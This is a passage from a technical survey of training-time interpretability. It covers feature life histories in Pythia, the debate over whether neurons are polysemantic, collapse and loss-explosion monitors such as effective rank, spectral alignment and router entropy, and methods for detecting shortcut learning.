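In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a fresh autoencoder at each of seven checkpoints and matched the features afterwards. They ran the same 20,000 token positions through every checkpoint and correlated the activations of every earlier feature with those of every later one. A standard algorithm then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They accepted a pair only if its correlation was at least 0.5, and a chain of accepted pairs makes up a feature's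 life history.

In the four layers studied of Pythia-160M, 51 features stayed matched in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, as did 49 features in Pythia-410M. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of these "carriers" in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M were already present. The inputs that activated a carrier had largely settled by then, but its direction was only about as similar to its final direction as a random one would be.

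Stecher and colleagues chose the carriers because their activation patterns stayed similar, so the early stability of those patterns is partly a result of the selection. The selection does not explain the late movement of the directions, which agrees with what Xu and colleagues found with a different method.

The paper also reports that the carriers had organised 64% of the active features in Pythia-160M and 53% in Pythia-410M by the end of training, up from 31% and 23% at step 1,000. A feature counts as organised if a chain of overlaps links it to a carrier. At each link, the narrower feature must activate largely on tokens where the broader one does too, and the overlap must exceed chance.

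This growth does not show that carriers help other features form, because a feature that fires on many tokens will tend to contain narrower ones. Some of the links also have no obvious meaning. For example, one carrier responds to words that open a sentence, such as "Although" and "However", but its descendants include a feature for past-tense verbs. A good control would be to count the descendants of the same number of equally broad but short-lived features.

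Stecher and colleagues tested whether the carriers matter to performance by replacing all of them, in all four layers at once, with their average values. They did the same to two comparison groups of about the same size. One contained features that were also broad but had not persisted, and the other contained narrow features with no descendants, matched for layer and how often they fired.

| Features removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M (95% interval) | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M (95% interval) |
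|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Matched narrow features | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The carriers matter, but the evidence that persistence adds something to breadth is clear only in the larger model. In the smaller model, the intervals for persistent and non-persistent features overlap.

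The carriers that matter are also the hardest to interpret. In Pythia-160M, removing the 19 carriers without a confident label, many of which responded to encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, although the interval was very wide (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the 32 with clearer meanings raised it by 0.001. This seems to support the objection that the result merely reflects how text is split into tokens, though the paper argues that it answers that objection.

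Another experiment put each carrier's direction from step 1,000 into the final model's autoencoder. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than removing the carriers did. So even if a feature still fires on the same inputs, its old direction may not work in a later checkpoint.

Stecher and colleagues could also predict from activation patterns at step 1,000 which features would become carriers. Given one future carrier and one other feature, their predictor ranked the carrier higher about 80% of the time. But carriers are rare, and only four of the 37 features it ranked highest in Pythia-160M were carriers. The predictor forecasts which features will last, not whether a failure will occur.

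In one event that does resemble a failure, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's validation loss kept improving. Ten times as much autoencoder training recovered only one more feature at the final checkpoint, so the cause was probably a change in the layer's activations. But the drop also partly reflects a limit of the autoencoder, which had to use exactly 32 features per token and so was a poor fit for activations that by the end occupied only about 13 directions. The steady fall in the loss gives no reason to think the model had lost anything it needed.

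### Neurons with several jobs

All of these methods assume that individual neurons are too ambiguous to track. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so its activation is ambiguous, like that of the mixed neurons in the skin lesion classifier. Its average activation could have stayed level during training even if it had switched from responding mostly to cats to responding mostly to cars.

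The superposition account attributes this to a shortage of neurons. Small networks trained on artificial data do store more features than they have dimensions when the features are rarely active together. Sparse autoencoders have also revealed curve detectors in InceptionV1 that were not apparent from its individual neurons.

The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons to represent every concept separately. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts along the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere. An autoencoder would help here too, even though there is no superposition.

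*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread its main examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original examples. In the best-known circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly to save space. On re-examination, no later neuron used that combination to recover the car feature.

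Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. This is a serious problem for the superposition account of that layer, since the network had no more neurons than before. In smaller versions, the neurons were coarser, such as one for many kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things.

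For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations, and Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata acknowledges that this figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one function, and explains most of the remaining mixtures as neurons that came to detect related things during training. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", a combination that looks arbitrary if one sees only the trained neuron.

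A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of another Qwen model raised the loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neurons would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, so a description that covered only a neuron's main role could still do well. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are polysemantic.

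The sparsity result depends on whether one counts the share of neurons or their number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This increase makes a complete account of a large model's computation harder to read, even if every neuron is clear. The counts give little evidence of how many jobs each neuron has, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% estimate.

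Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that some of the ambiguity comes from looking only at what activates a neuron. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it pushes the output towards "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

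### Tracking neurons directly

If Cammarata is broadly right, tracking becomes much simpler. A developer could run the reference inputs through each checkpoint and record what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output, without training a second model or introducing reconstruction error. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did something similar in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, comparing each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

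A neuron's meaning can change during training even though its position in the layer doesn't. The "do it yourself" neuron changed a great deal, and attention heads in Pythia swapped roles while performance stayed stable. Records of a neuron therefore need to include its weaker activations, where a new function may show up first. If superposition is common, even these records may not be enough, because a concept could shift across many neurons at once while each one changed only slightly. It would then be easier to track the concept's direction than the individual neurons.

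The two sides may also be describing different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. Goodfire's evidence on language models comes from MLP neurons, while SAE-Track, the crosscoders and the life histories used the residual stream. Even if the neurons are free of superposition, those methods would still be needed, because the stream also carries the output of the attention heads. For a new run, it would make sense to track the MLP neurons first, since that takes the least computation, and to train autoencoders on the residual stream when the neurons don't explain a change in behaviour.

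## Detecting collapsing representations before the loss rises

Tracking neurons and learned features can show what changed inside a network, but each layer has thousands of them, so a single number for the whole layer is easier to follow during a run. A common choice is effective rank, which counts the directions that a layer's representations really use. If it falls while the loss still looks normal, the layer may be collapsing, and the developer may have time to lower the learning rate or return to an earlier checkpoint. However, effective rank also falls quite often when nothing is wrong, which limits its usefulness as a warning.

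### Effective rank

The calculation starts with a matrix that has one row per reference input, containing that input's representation minus the average representation. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions along which the rows vary and gives each direction a singular value $\sigma_i$, which measures the spread along it. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values:

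$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values have shares of 0.25 each, so the entropy is $\ln 4$ and the effective rank is 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.168 and an effective rank of about 1.18. The representations still vary in four directions, but nearly all of the spread is along one of them. Doubling every activation doesn't change the shares, so it doesn't change the effective rank.

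*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) normalises the squares of the singular values instead, which gives the largest ones more weight. Singular values with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective rank of 2.56 by the formula above and 1.33 by this one. Effective ranks from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same definition.

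Collapse degrades a representation when it removes a distinction that later layers need. In the Dominoes classifier, later layers can't distinguish coats from dresses if the spread along the direction that separates them shrinks to zero. If the spread shrinks to 1% of its earlier size, a later layer can multiply it by 100 and recover the distinction, as long as rounding errors haven't obscured it. Effective rank falls in both cases, so a fall doesn't show whether the distinction can still be recovered.

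Effective rank can also miss a real loss of information. In the example with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, completely removing the fourth direction lowers the effective rank only from 1.18 to 1.12, even if that direction held all of the layer's information about the garment.

This is a realistic worry for language models. Li and colleagues removed directions from the representations of trained models, then tested the models on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions where random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25.

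| Model | Original accuracy | Ten widest directions removed | Only the ten widest kept | Only the 50 widest kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

The models still worked without the ten widest directions, which influence effective rank the most, but could hardly do anything with only those ten. Keeping only ten directions is a harsh test because the rest of the model was trained with all of them, and a model trained under that limit might perform better. Even so, it makes sense to plot effective rank alongside a probe for whatever distinction the task needs.

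### Falling rank in healthy models

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia models, using the last layer's representation of the last token in each reference text. The effective rank rose and fell while the loss decreased almost steadily. During the first steps, as the learning rate ramped up, the representations rapidly collapsed onto a few directions, and checkpoints from this period produced repetitive text mostly unrelated to the prompt. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold, before falling again as the representations varied mainly along the directions where their spread was widest. In OLMo-2-7B, further rises and falls followed.

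Performance improved during the late fall in effective rank. While the rank was growing, the Pythia models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. This match levelled off at about the time the rank began to fall, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply. An alarm for falling effective rank would have gone off while the models were learning to answer these questions.

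Li and colleagues found a possible explanation for this in a small model. They trained a linear network to choose among classes, and it reproduced all three phases when some classes were more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes. The network separated the common classes first. It then had to fit the rare ones into directions already in use, and the widest direction grew fastest. The late fall disappeared when they removed either condition. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are much more common than others and the vocabulary is far larger than the width of a layer. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence linking the phases to abilities in full-size models is only correlational.

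Effective rank can rise or fall in later stages of training. In a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, it rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better on competition mathematics than before that stage when given 16 attempts per problem, but worse when given 256. The fall in rank accompanied a loss of variety in the answers, which could be an acceptable trade-off for solving more problems in fewer attempts.

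Effective rank, like compression in the information plane, falls in good runs as well as bad ones, so its level and direction mean little without an expected curve to compare them with. *SADL*'s paired reference runs provide one, but they double the compute. The three phases appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, so a small model trained with the same recipe might provide a rough substitute. One would still need to check that the phases come at comparable points in the two runs.

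### Clusters in self-supervised encoders

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a different measure of a representation's state, which also needs no labels. A small model fits a set of round clusters, all with the same width, to the encoder's outputs without affecting the encoder's training. The clusters' precision $\beta$ is one divided by their variance, so narrow clusters have a high precision.

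Suppose all $K$ cluster centres start at the average output. Moving them apart along a direction in which the outputs have variance $\sigma^2$ changes the fitting loss with a curvature of

$$\frac{\beta}{K}\left(1 - \beta\sigma^2\right)$$

If this is positive, the centres slide back together. If it is negative, they separate and distinct clusters form. The widest direction is the first to turn negative, at the critical precision

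$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the outputs along that direction. The ratio $\beta/\beta_c$ equals $\beta\lambda_{\max}$, so it compares the overall spread with the width of a cluster. If the outputs have a variance of 4 along their widest direction and each cluster has a variance of 1, the ratio is 4. Clusters can form once it exceeds 1.

A collapsing representation can still have a high ratio. If its spread stays the same along the widest direction but shrinks along all the others, the fitted clusters become narrower and the ratio rises, even though the representation has lost most of its directions.

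Yang tested the ratio on DINO, a method that trains an image encoder without labels. A student network learns to match a teacher network's outputs on different views of the same picture, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Both networks could meet this objective by giving every picture the same output, so DINO includes several safeguards against collapse. One safeguard, sharpening, makes the teacher's output distribution more peaked.

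In one set of experiments, Yang trained encoders for 50 epochs on small colour photographs. Without sharpening, the logarithm of the ratio differed from that of the healthy run by half a unit at epoch 2. Cluster accuracy, which measures how well the encoder's clusters match the true classes, didn't differ noticeably until epoch 10, so the ratio provided about eight epochs of warning. Accuracy ended at about 25%, against 55% in the healthy run. Removing either the moving average or another safeguard made the encoder collapse from the start, leaving no lead time to measure.

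Another encoder had all the safeguards but trained on batches of 32 pictures instead of 256. Its ratio also separated from the healthy run's by about half a log unit at epoch 2, when the difference in training loss was still within the noise. This encoder ended at about 70%, better than the healthy run. Yang puts the lead time at about 48 epochs, counting from epoch 2 to the end of training, but eight epochs is the fairer figure because cluster accuracy had already diverged by epoch 10.

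The improvement may have occurred because the ratio reflected how many steps each encoder had trained for. With batches an eighth of the size, an encoder takes eight times as many training steps per epoch, so by epoch 2 it was further along than the healthy one.

The log ratio responded even sooner to changes made in the middle of training. Yang trained an encoder normally for two epochs on photographs from 100 classes, then changed one setting. Twenty-five batches after the batch size dropped to 32, the log ratio was 6.98, compared with 6.48 in an unchanged run. The losses were 6.869 and 6.809. When the teacher began to copy the student at every step, with no moving average, the log ratio jumped from 6.22 to 8.12 within one batch. The ratio therefore rose both after a change that Yang classes as catastrophic and after one that had helped in the 50-epoch experiment.

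A sensitive measure like this can show a developer that two runs differ, but not which one is failing. An alarm for any large difference would have stopped the best encoder in the 50-epoch experiment. Each setting had only one seed, and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing the curves, so it isn't clear how often two healthy runs would differ by half a log unit.

The ratio can also falsely indicate success early in training. Yang trained small transformers on modular addition, a task where test accuracy can stay near zero for thousands of steps after the network has memorised the training examples. The ratio passed 1 within 60 steps in all 15 runs. Twelve runs eventually generalised, some after about 1,000 steps and others after nearly 40,000. The three runs without weight decay had not generalised after 50,000 steps, although they reached the highest ratios.

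### Loss explosions in language models

The main fear when training a large language model is a loss explosion, where the loss suddenly rises sharply and the model becomes useless. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) describes a monitor based on how a weight matrix's growth can become self-reinforcing.

Every weight matrix amplifies one input direction more than any other. Call that direction $u$, the output direction it produces $v$, and the amount of amplification the spectral norm. If $h_b$ is the layer's input for example $b$ and $g_b$ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, a training step changes the spectral norm by approximately

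$$\Delta\lVert W\rVert \approx -\eta\sum_b (h_b\cdot u)(g_b\cdot v)$$

In a healthy layer, some inputs point along $u$ and others against it, so $h_b \cdot u$ has mixed signs and the terms tend to cancel. If nearly all the inputs are on the same side, the terms can add up, and the norm can grow step after step. Spectral Alignment measures how each input lines up with $u$ and tracks the distribution of these values. Their average is normally near zero, so a large shift away from zero is the warning sign.

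The study tested this on two kinds of failure. In GPT-2 with FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention, the average alignment fell below −0.2 at around step 6,600, about 4,400 steps before the loss exploded near step 11,000. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the instability was in a feed-forward block, the average reached about −0.2 by step 76, about 570 steps before the loss exploded near step 647. In the matching stable runs, the alignment stayed centred on zero.

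The usual monitors did worse. In the GPT-2 run, the size of the gradient fell from 0.08 to 0.01 as the problem developed, and in the Qwen run it stayed at about 0.01, the same as in the stable run. In hindsight, the spectral norm separated the failing runs from the stable ones, but a value of 7.5 was harmless in GPT-2, while about 2.5 preceded the failure in Qwen. The largest activation gave an early sign in GPT-2 and almost none in Qwen. A signal that has a natural zero and looks the same in two architectures is easier to interpret, because the developer doesn't need a healthy copy of the run for comparison.

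However, the evidence on false alarms comes from only two stable runs, one per setting. That is too few to establish how often the alignment drifts harmlessly, especially in a run a hundred times longer. The study's theory also covers only simple networks with ReLU units, so the results on transformers are supported only by experiments.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, begin with a known fault and work out where its first lasting trace should appear. When FlashAttention computes gradients at low precision, some of the rounding errors lean the same way each time. If the average error is a matrix $M$, the total after $n$ samples is

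$$nM + \text{a random part that grows like }\sqrt{n}$$

After 10,000 samples the systematic part has grown 10,000-fold and the random part only about 100-fold. Because $M$ has few directions, the recent changes to the weights should become concentrated in those directions. The weights themselves are a poor place to look, since their large starting values hide the change. Huang and colleagues therefore take the difference between the current weights and those from 500 steps earlier, and compute its stable rank:

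$$\text{srank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

This is another count of the directions in use. It equals 4 for four equal singular values and approaches 1 as one value becomes much larger than the others.

To test the idea, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any one token, and imitated the fault by deleting digits from numbers in the attention gradients. In the most severe version, the stable rank of recent weight changes at step 15,000 was 51% of its value in a healthy run, while the stable rank of the weights themselves was 96% of its healthy value. The changes were 104% of their normal size, so tracking only their size would have missed the problem. The loss and the gradient norm were still falling at step 15,000, and the model was still improving on a test of common-sense reasoning. The loss started to rise near step 19,000.

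A milder version of the fault didn't raise the loss until about step 36,000. Huang and colleagues found a more sensitive measurement for such cases. Attention scores depend on the query and key weights only through the product $W_qW_k^\top$, so they tracked the change in that product and computed its effective rank from squared singular values. At step 35,000, the effective rank was 25.8% lower than in the healthy run by this measure, and 16.6% lower when they used the query and key weights directly. For the mildest version, the figures were 9.9% and 3.5%. They don't report a rise in the loss for that version, so the 9.9% could be a very early warning or a false alarm.

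The method's weakness is that it needs a healthy run for comparison. Normal weight changes can also have a low rank, so only a departure from the healthy curve is meaningful, and a company training its largest model doesn't have a second copy. Huang and colleagues had a single healthy run and report no false-alarm rate. They also injected the fault that the monitor was designed to find, so their results show that the monitor detects it early, but not how many real loss explosions that fault causes.

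Their second monitor applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few specialised blocks, called experts (here 6 of 128). The monitor is the entropy of the router's probabilities for each token, which is at most $\ln 128 = 4.85$ and approaches zero when one expert takes all the weight. In runs whose loss included a term to balance the experts' workloads, higher learning rates produced deeper early falls in entropy. Several of those runs recovered after the first 1,000 steps, so an alarm for the early fall would have stopped them unnecessarily. The entropy stayed low only at the highest learning rate.

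A fixed entropy threshold wouldn't solve this either, because average router entropy across published models ranged from about 49% of the maximum in DeepSeek-V4-Flash to about 94% in GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

Using the two monitors together can help locate a fault. With the severe attention fault at step 15,000, router entropy was within 0.6% of the healthy run's, but the effective rank of the changes in the attention product was about 13% lower. This pattern would give an engineer good reason to check the attention code before adjusting the router.

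### Topology and firing patterns

Two other indicators use the arrangement of representations or the firing of individual units, and neither depends on a particular fault.

*Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (Kalinowski, 2026) links each representation to its nearest neighbours and tracks the shape of the resulting network across epochs. Its Collapse Index rises when the network loses separate pieces, loops and hollow spaces, or when small movements of the points could break the loops. Kalinowski set the weights of these components by hand.

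During fine-tuning on sentence similarity, changes in the index preceded drops in performance by about four to five epochs in two of three text encoders. In the third, BERT, the index was unreliable, and higher values tended to precede better scores. The lead times are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Kalinowski chose the best-fitting delay only from those that put the index first. Even an index that predicted nothing would therefore have shown a positive lead. Including a delay strengthened the correlation in only 52 to 66% of the configurations, depending on the encoder.

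The index also had mixed results against IsoScore, a simpler measure that, like effective rank, measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions. In the text encoders, the index reacted about 1.4 epochs earlier than IsoScore, but in models that learn facts with dates attached, it reacted first in only 30% of the experiments.

The Overfitting-Underfitting Indicator takes much less work to compute. Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *OUI as a Structural Observable*, count how many of the $B$ inputs in a batch activate each of a layer's $d$ units. If unit $j$ is active for $s_j$ of them, then

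$$\text{OUI} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\min(s_j,\, B - s_j)}{\lfloor B/2\rfloor}$$

In a batch of eight, a unit that fires for three inputs scores 0.75, and a unit that fires for all or none of them scores 0. If all the units in a layer score 0, they no longer distinguish between the inputs, a form of collapse that the loss might not yet reflect.

In an image classifier trained with seven strengths of weight decay, the seven curves had separated after about 15% of training, and their order predicted which settings would overfit or underfit. The good range varies between kinds of network. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, the networks that chose actions did best at fairly high values, while those that predicted future reward did best at intermediate ones. As with router entropy, a developer would have to find the right range from earlier runs of the same kind of network.

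### The standard of proof

A measure that changes before the loss does in one failed run is a candidate early warning, but it must pass several more tests before it is worth acting on.

The alarm rule has to be fixed in advance, including the layer, the threshold and how long the signal must stay beyond it. Lead time is then the time between the alarm and the failure. The rule also has to use only information available when the alarm would be raised. *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (La Quang, Ugail and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a stability index settles before accuracy does, but the index can't be computed until training ends because it uses its components' highest and lowest values over the whole run.

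Estimating a monitor's false-alarm rate takes many healthy runs. If a monitor raises no alarm in two healthy runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level, because a monitor with that rate would raise no alarm in both runs about 5% of the time. Bringing the upper limit below 5% takes 59 healthy runs without an alarm. Monitoring many layers makes false alarms more likely. If each of 100 layers had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm per run, 63% of healthy runs would have at least one.

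Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor catches nine of them but also goes off in 5% of the healthy runs. The monitor would raise nine real alarms and about 50 false ones. A developer who restarted the run at every alarm would waste far more work than the monitor saved.

The monitor should also work on architectures that were not used to choose its thresholds, and it must provide information beyond the loss curve and the gradient norm, which most developers already record. A fair comparison gives each signal its own best alarm rule at the same false-alarm rate. An alarm that waits until the loss visibly explodes uses the loss curve poorly, and almost any internal measure will beat that alarm.

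Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, provide the baseline to beat. They trained 23,788 networks for up to 15 epochs, using three architectures and two datasets of small images. They varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and use of batch normalisation, and deliberately included many settings near the border between success and failure. They counted a run as failed if its loss became infinite or undefined, or if its final accuracy was below a preset level.

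A predictor built from decision trees received each run's settings and measurements from its first few epochs. The measurements were the loss, the training accuracy, the growth of the weights, the share of inactive units in one layer, and how consistently the gradients pointed in the same direction from batch to batch. On settings held back until the end, predictions made after five epochs had an AUROC of 0.991 to 0.999 for failure (1 is perfect), depending on the architecture and dataset.

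The loss and accuracy curves provided most of the predictive power. Naik and colleagues compared a predictor that used only these curves with one that also used gradient and weight measurements. Neither predictor used the settings. Adding the internal measurements raised the AUROC by between 0.002 and 0.021 across two tasks, predicting failure and predicting whether a run would end in the better half. The gain was statistically clear every time but often too small to matter. A new measure of collapse therefore has little room to improve predictions of this kind of failure, and a correlation with failure would not be enough to show that it adds useful information to the curves.

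Naik and colleagues tested how well a predictor fitted to one network could pick the better half of another network's runs. Between convolutional networks, the AUROC was at least 0.979. Moving from the convolutional network ResNet-18 to a network with no convolutional layers reduced it to 0.716 on one of the datasets. If a monitor has been tested on only one architecture, its performance could drop as much on another without anyone knowing.

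The baseline includes no language models, and predicting that a network will fail within 15 epochs because of a bad learning rate is a different problem from predicting that one will fail after months because of a rounding error. The near-perfect scores may also be somewhat inflated, since many of the test settings were probably close to ones the predictor was trained on.

The predictor missed 19 of 289 failures. Most of these runs looked like ordinary, moderate learning for five epochs, then levelled off just below the required accuracy or collapsed towards chance. Effective rank and Spectral Alignment are supposed to catch late collapses like these. A good test would be to add both measures to the predictor and count how many of the 19 failures it then catches without raising more false alarms.

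## Detecting reliance on shortcuts during training

Unlike a loss explosion, reliance on a shortcut may never show up in the loss during training, because the shortcut helps reduce the loss. The Breakout agents that depended on the colour of the bricks scored normally until someone recoloured the bricks.

The validation set usually doesn't reveal a shortcut either. Developers tend to set aside part of the data they collected for validation, so if every coat in that data sits under a 0, every coat in the validation set does too. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* as a common reason why developers overestimate how well a model will generalise. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, which predicted the disease because some hospitals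 had more cases than others.

A developer who has pictures that break the correlation can measure accuracy on them at every checkpoint, which is simpler than any of the methods below. But such pictures are often scarce, and Delzer and Bender found that choosing models and settings became unreliable when the validation set held very few of them. Internal measures are most useful in that situation, although researchers testing them nearly always need clean data to establish that the network was using the shortcut.

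### A fall in mutual information

If a white patch gives away the answer, a network can ignore nearly everything else in the picture. In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a network's representation should therefore hold less information about the input when the network starts to use a shortcut. They added a small white patch to one corner of every even digit in a training set of handwritten digits, trained a classifier to tell odd from even, and tracked $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information between the picture $X$ and the network's representation $Z$.

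The information rose at first and then fell sharply. The loss on clean test pictures started to grow at about the time the information began to fall, so the network seems to have been learning about digits before it switched to the patch. Information about the label was high whether or not the training set had patches. A saliency map confirmed that the network trained with patches relied mostly on the patch.

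Adnan and colleagues also varied the share of even digits with a patch from 50% to 100%. At 80%, the rule "patch means even, no patch means odd" is right for 90% of the pictures, so the network still needs the shape of the digit to classify the rest. The information settled at a lower value as the share rose, but it fell much less at shares below 100% than at 100%.

A similar pattern appeared when a network was trained to predict the male or female label of face photographs from the CelebA dataset. The photographs were selected so that everyone labelled male had black hair and everyone labelled female had blonde hair. Information about the input settled at a lower level than in a run without this shortcut, where it kept rising.

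The method has serious limits as a monitor. Adnan and colleagues computed an upper bound on the information, and the bound can fall when the information doesn't. They also used infinitely wide networks because these make the mathematics tractable. Such networks behave like linear models, so the results may not apply well to ordinary networks, whose internal features change a great deal during training.

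Even an exact measurement would be hard to interpret, because networks often compress their inputs in healthy training too, as the dispute over compression showed. The partial patches, which are closer to most real shortcuts, mainly lowered the final level. A developer would need a comparison run on data without the shortcut to recognise that level as low, and would have little need for the monitor if such data were available.

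### Prediction depth

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used a measure that works on ordinary networks. It comes from *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021), which argues that a network effectively decides easy examples after a few layers and uses more layers for hard ones. A simple probe at each layer finds the training examples with the most similar activations and predicts their most common label. The prediction depth of an input $x$ is the first layer after which the probe's answer no longer changes:

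$$\text{PD}(x) = \min\{k : f_k(x) = f_i(x) \text{ for all } i > k\}$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the answer at layer $k$. If the probes at six successive layers answer dress, coat, dress, coat, coat, coat, the prediction depth is 4.

Murali and colleagues argue that a cue with no real connection to the task is harmful only if it is easier for the network to learn than the intended feature. They call such a cue harmful if breaking its correlation with the label would make the training task harder, and benign otherwise. Whether a cue is harmful depends on the network. For example, a white patch whose position gives away the label is harmful for a network that is sensitive to position and benign for one that ignores it.

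One experiment used Dominoes images with perfectly matched halves. The top half was the shortcut cue, and the bottom half was what the network was supposed to use. After training, the researchers blanked out the top half and measured accuracy again.

| Top half (mean depth) | Bottom half (mean depth) | Validation accuracy | Accuracy with top half blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (2.2) | Garment (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
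| Plane or car (6.8) | Garment (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| Plane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Character with white patch (1.1) | Digit (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |
| Plane or car (6.8) | Digit (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.5% |

Validation accuracy was about 99% or higher in every row, so it could not be used to predict which networks would fail. The depths predicted this correctly each time. They were less reliable for predicting how badly a network would fail. The patch was the easiest cue, yet it left an average accuracy of almost 69%, with a standard deviation of 20 points over four runs.

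A developer could use this during training by plotting how many examples have each prediction depth and looking for a peak in the early layers. Murali and colleagues tried it on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, training a 121-layer network to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead. After the first epoch, the plot had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two hardly changed afterwards, and Grad-CAM maps suggested that the early layers were using drains and other irrelevant marks. The trained network had an AUROC of 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 0.74 when they didn't. In the study's other datasets with shortcuts, the early peak was visible by the second epoch.

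Measurements of usable information agree with those of prediction depth. When all the patients with a collapsed lung had drains, the mean prediction depth was 53, and the uncertainty left after a network was given the X-ray was 0.117. When none had drains, the mean depth was 75 and the remaining uncertainty was 0.232.

Prediction depth is a much more practical monitor than mutual information, but an early peak is suspicious only if the task should be hard. For example, telling a 0 from a 1 has a mean depth of 2.2 even without a shortcut. Murali and colleagues could call the X-ray peaks suspicious because radiologists find the diagnosis difficult, but many tasks have no comparable measure of difficulty. They also don't give a threshold or a false-alarm rate.

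A harmful shortcut can also fail to produce an early peak because it is too difficult for the early layers to recognise. By the paper's own measurements, a garment (3.9) would be a harmful cue for telling planes from cars (6.8), but the network would recognise it only in the middle layers. The same may well be true of backgrounds in natural photographs.

### Forecasting the failure from training measurements

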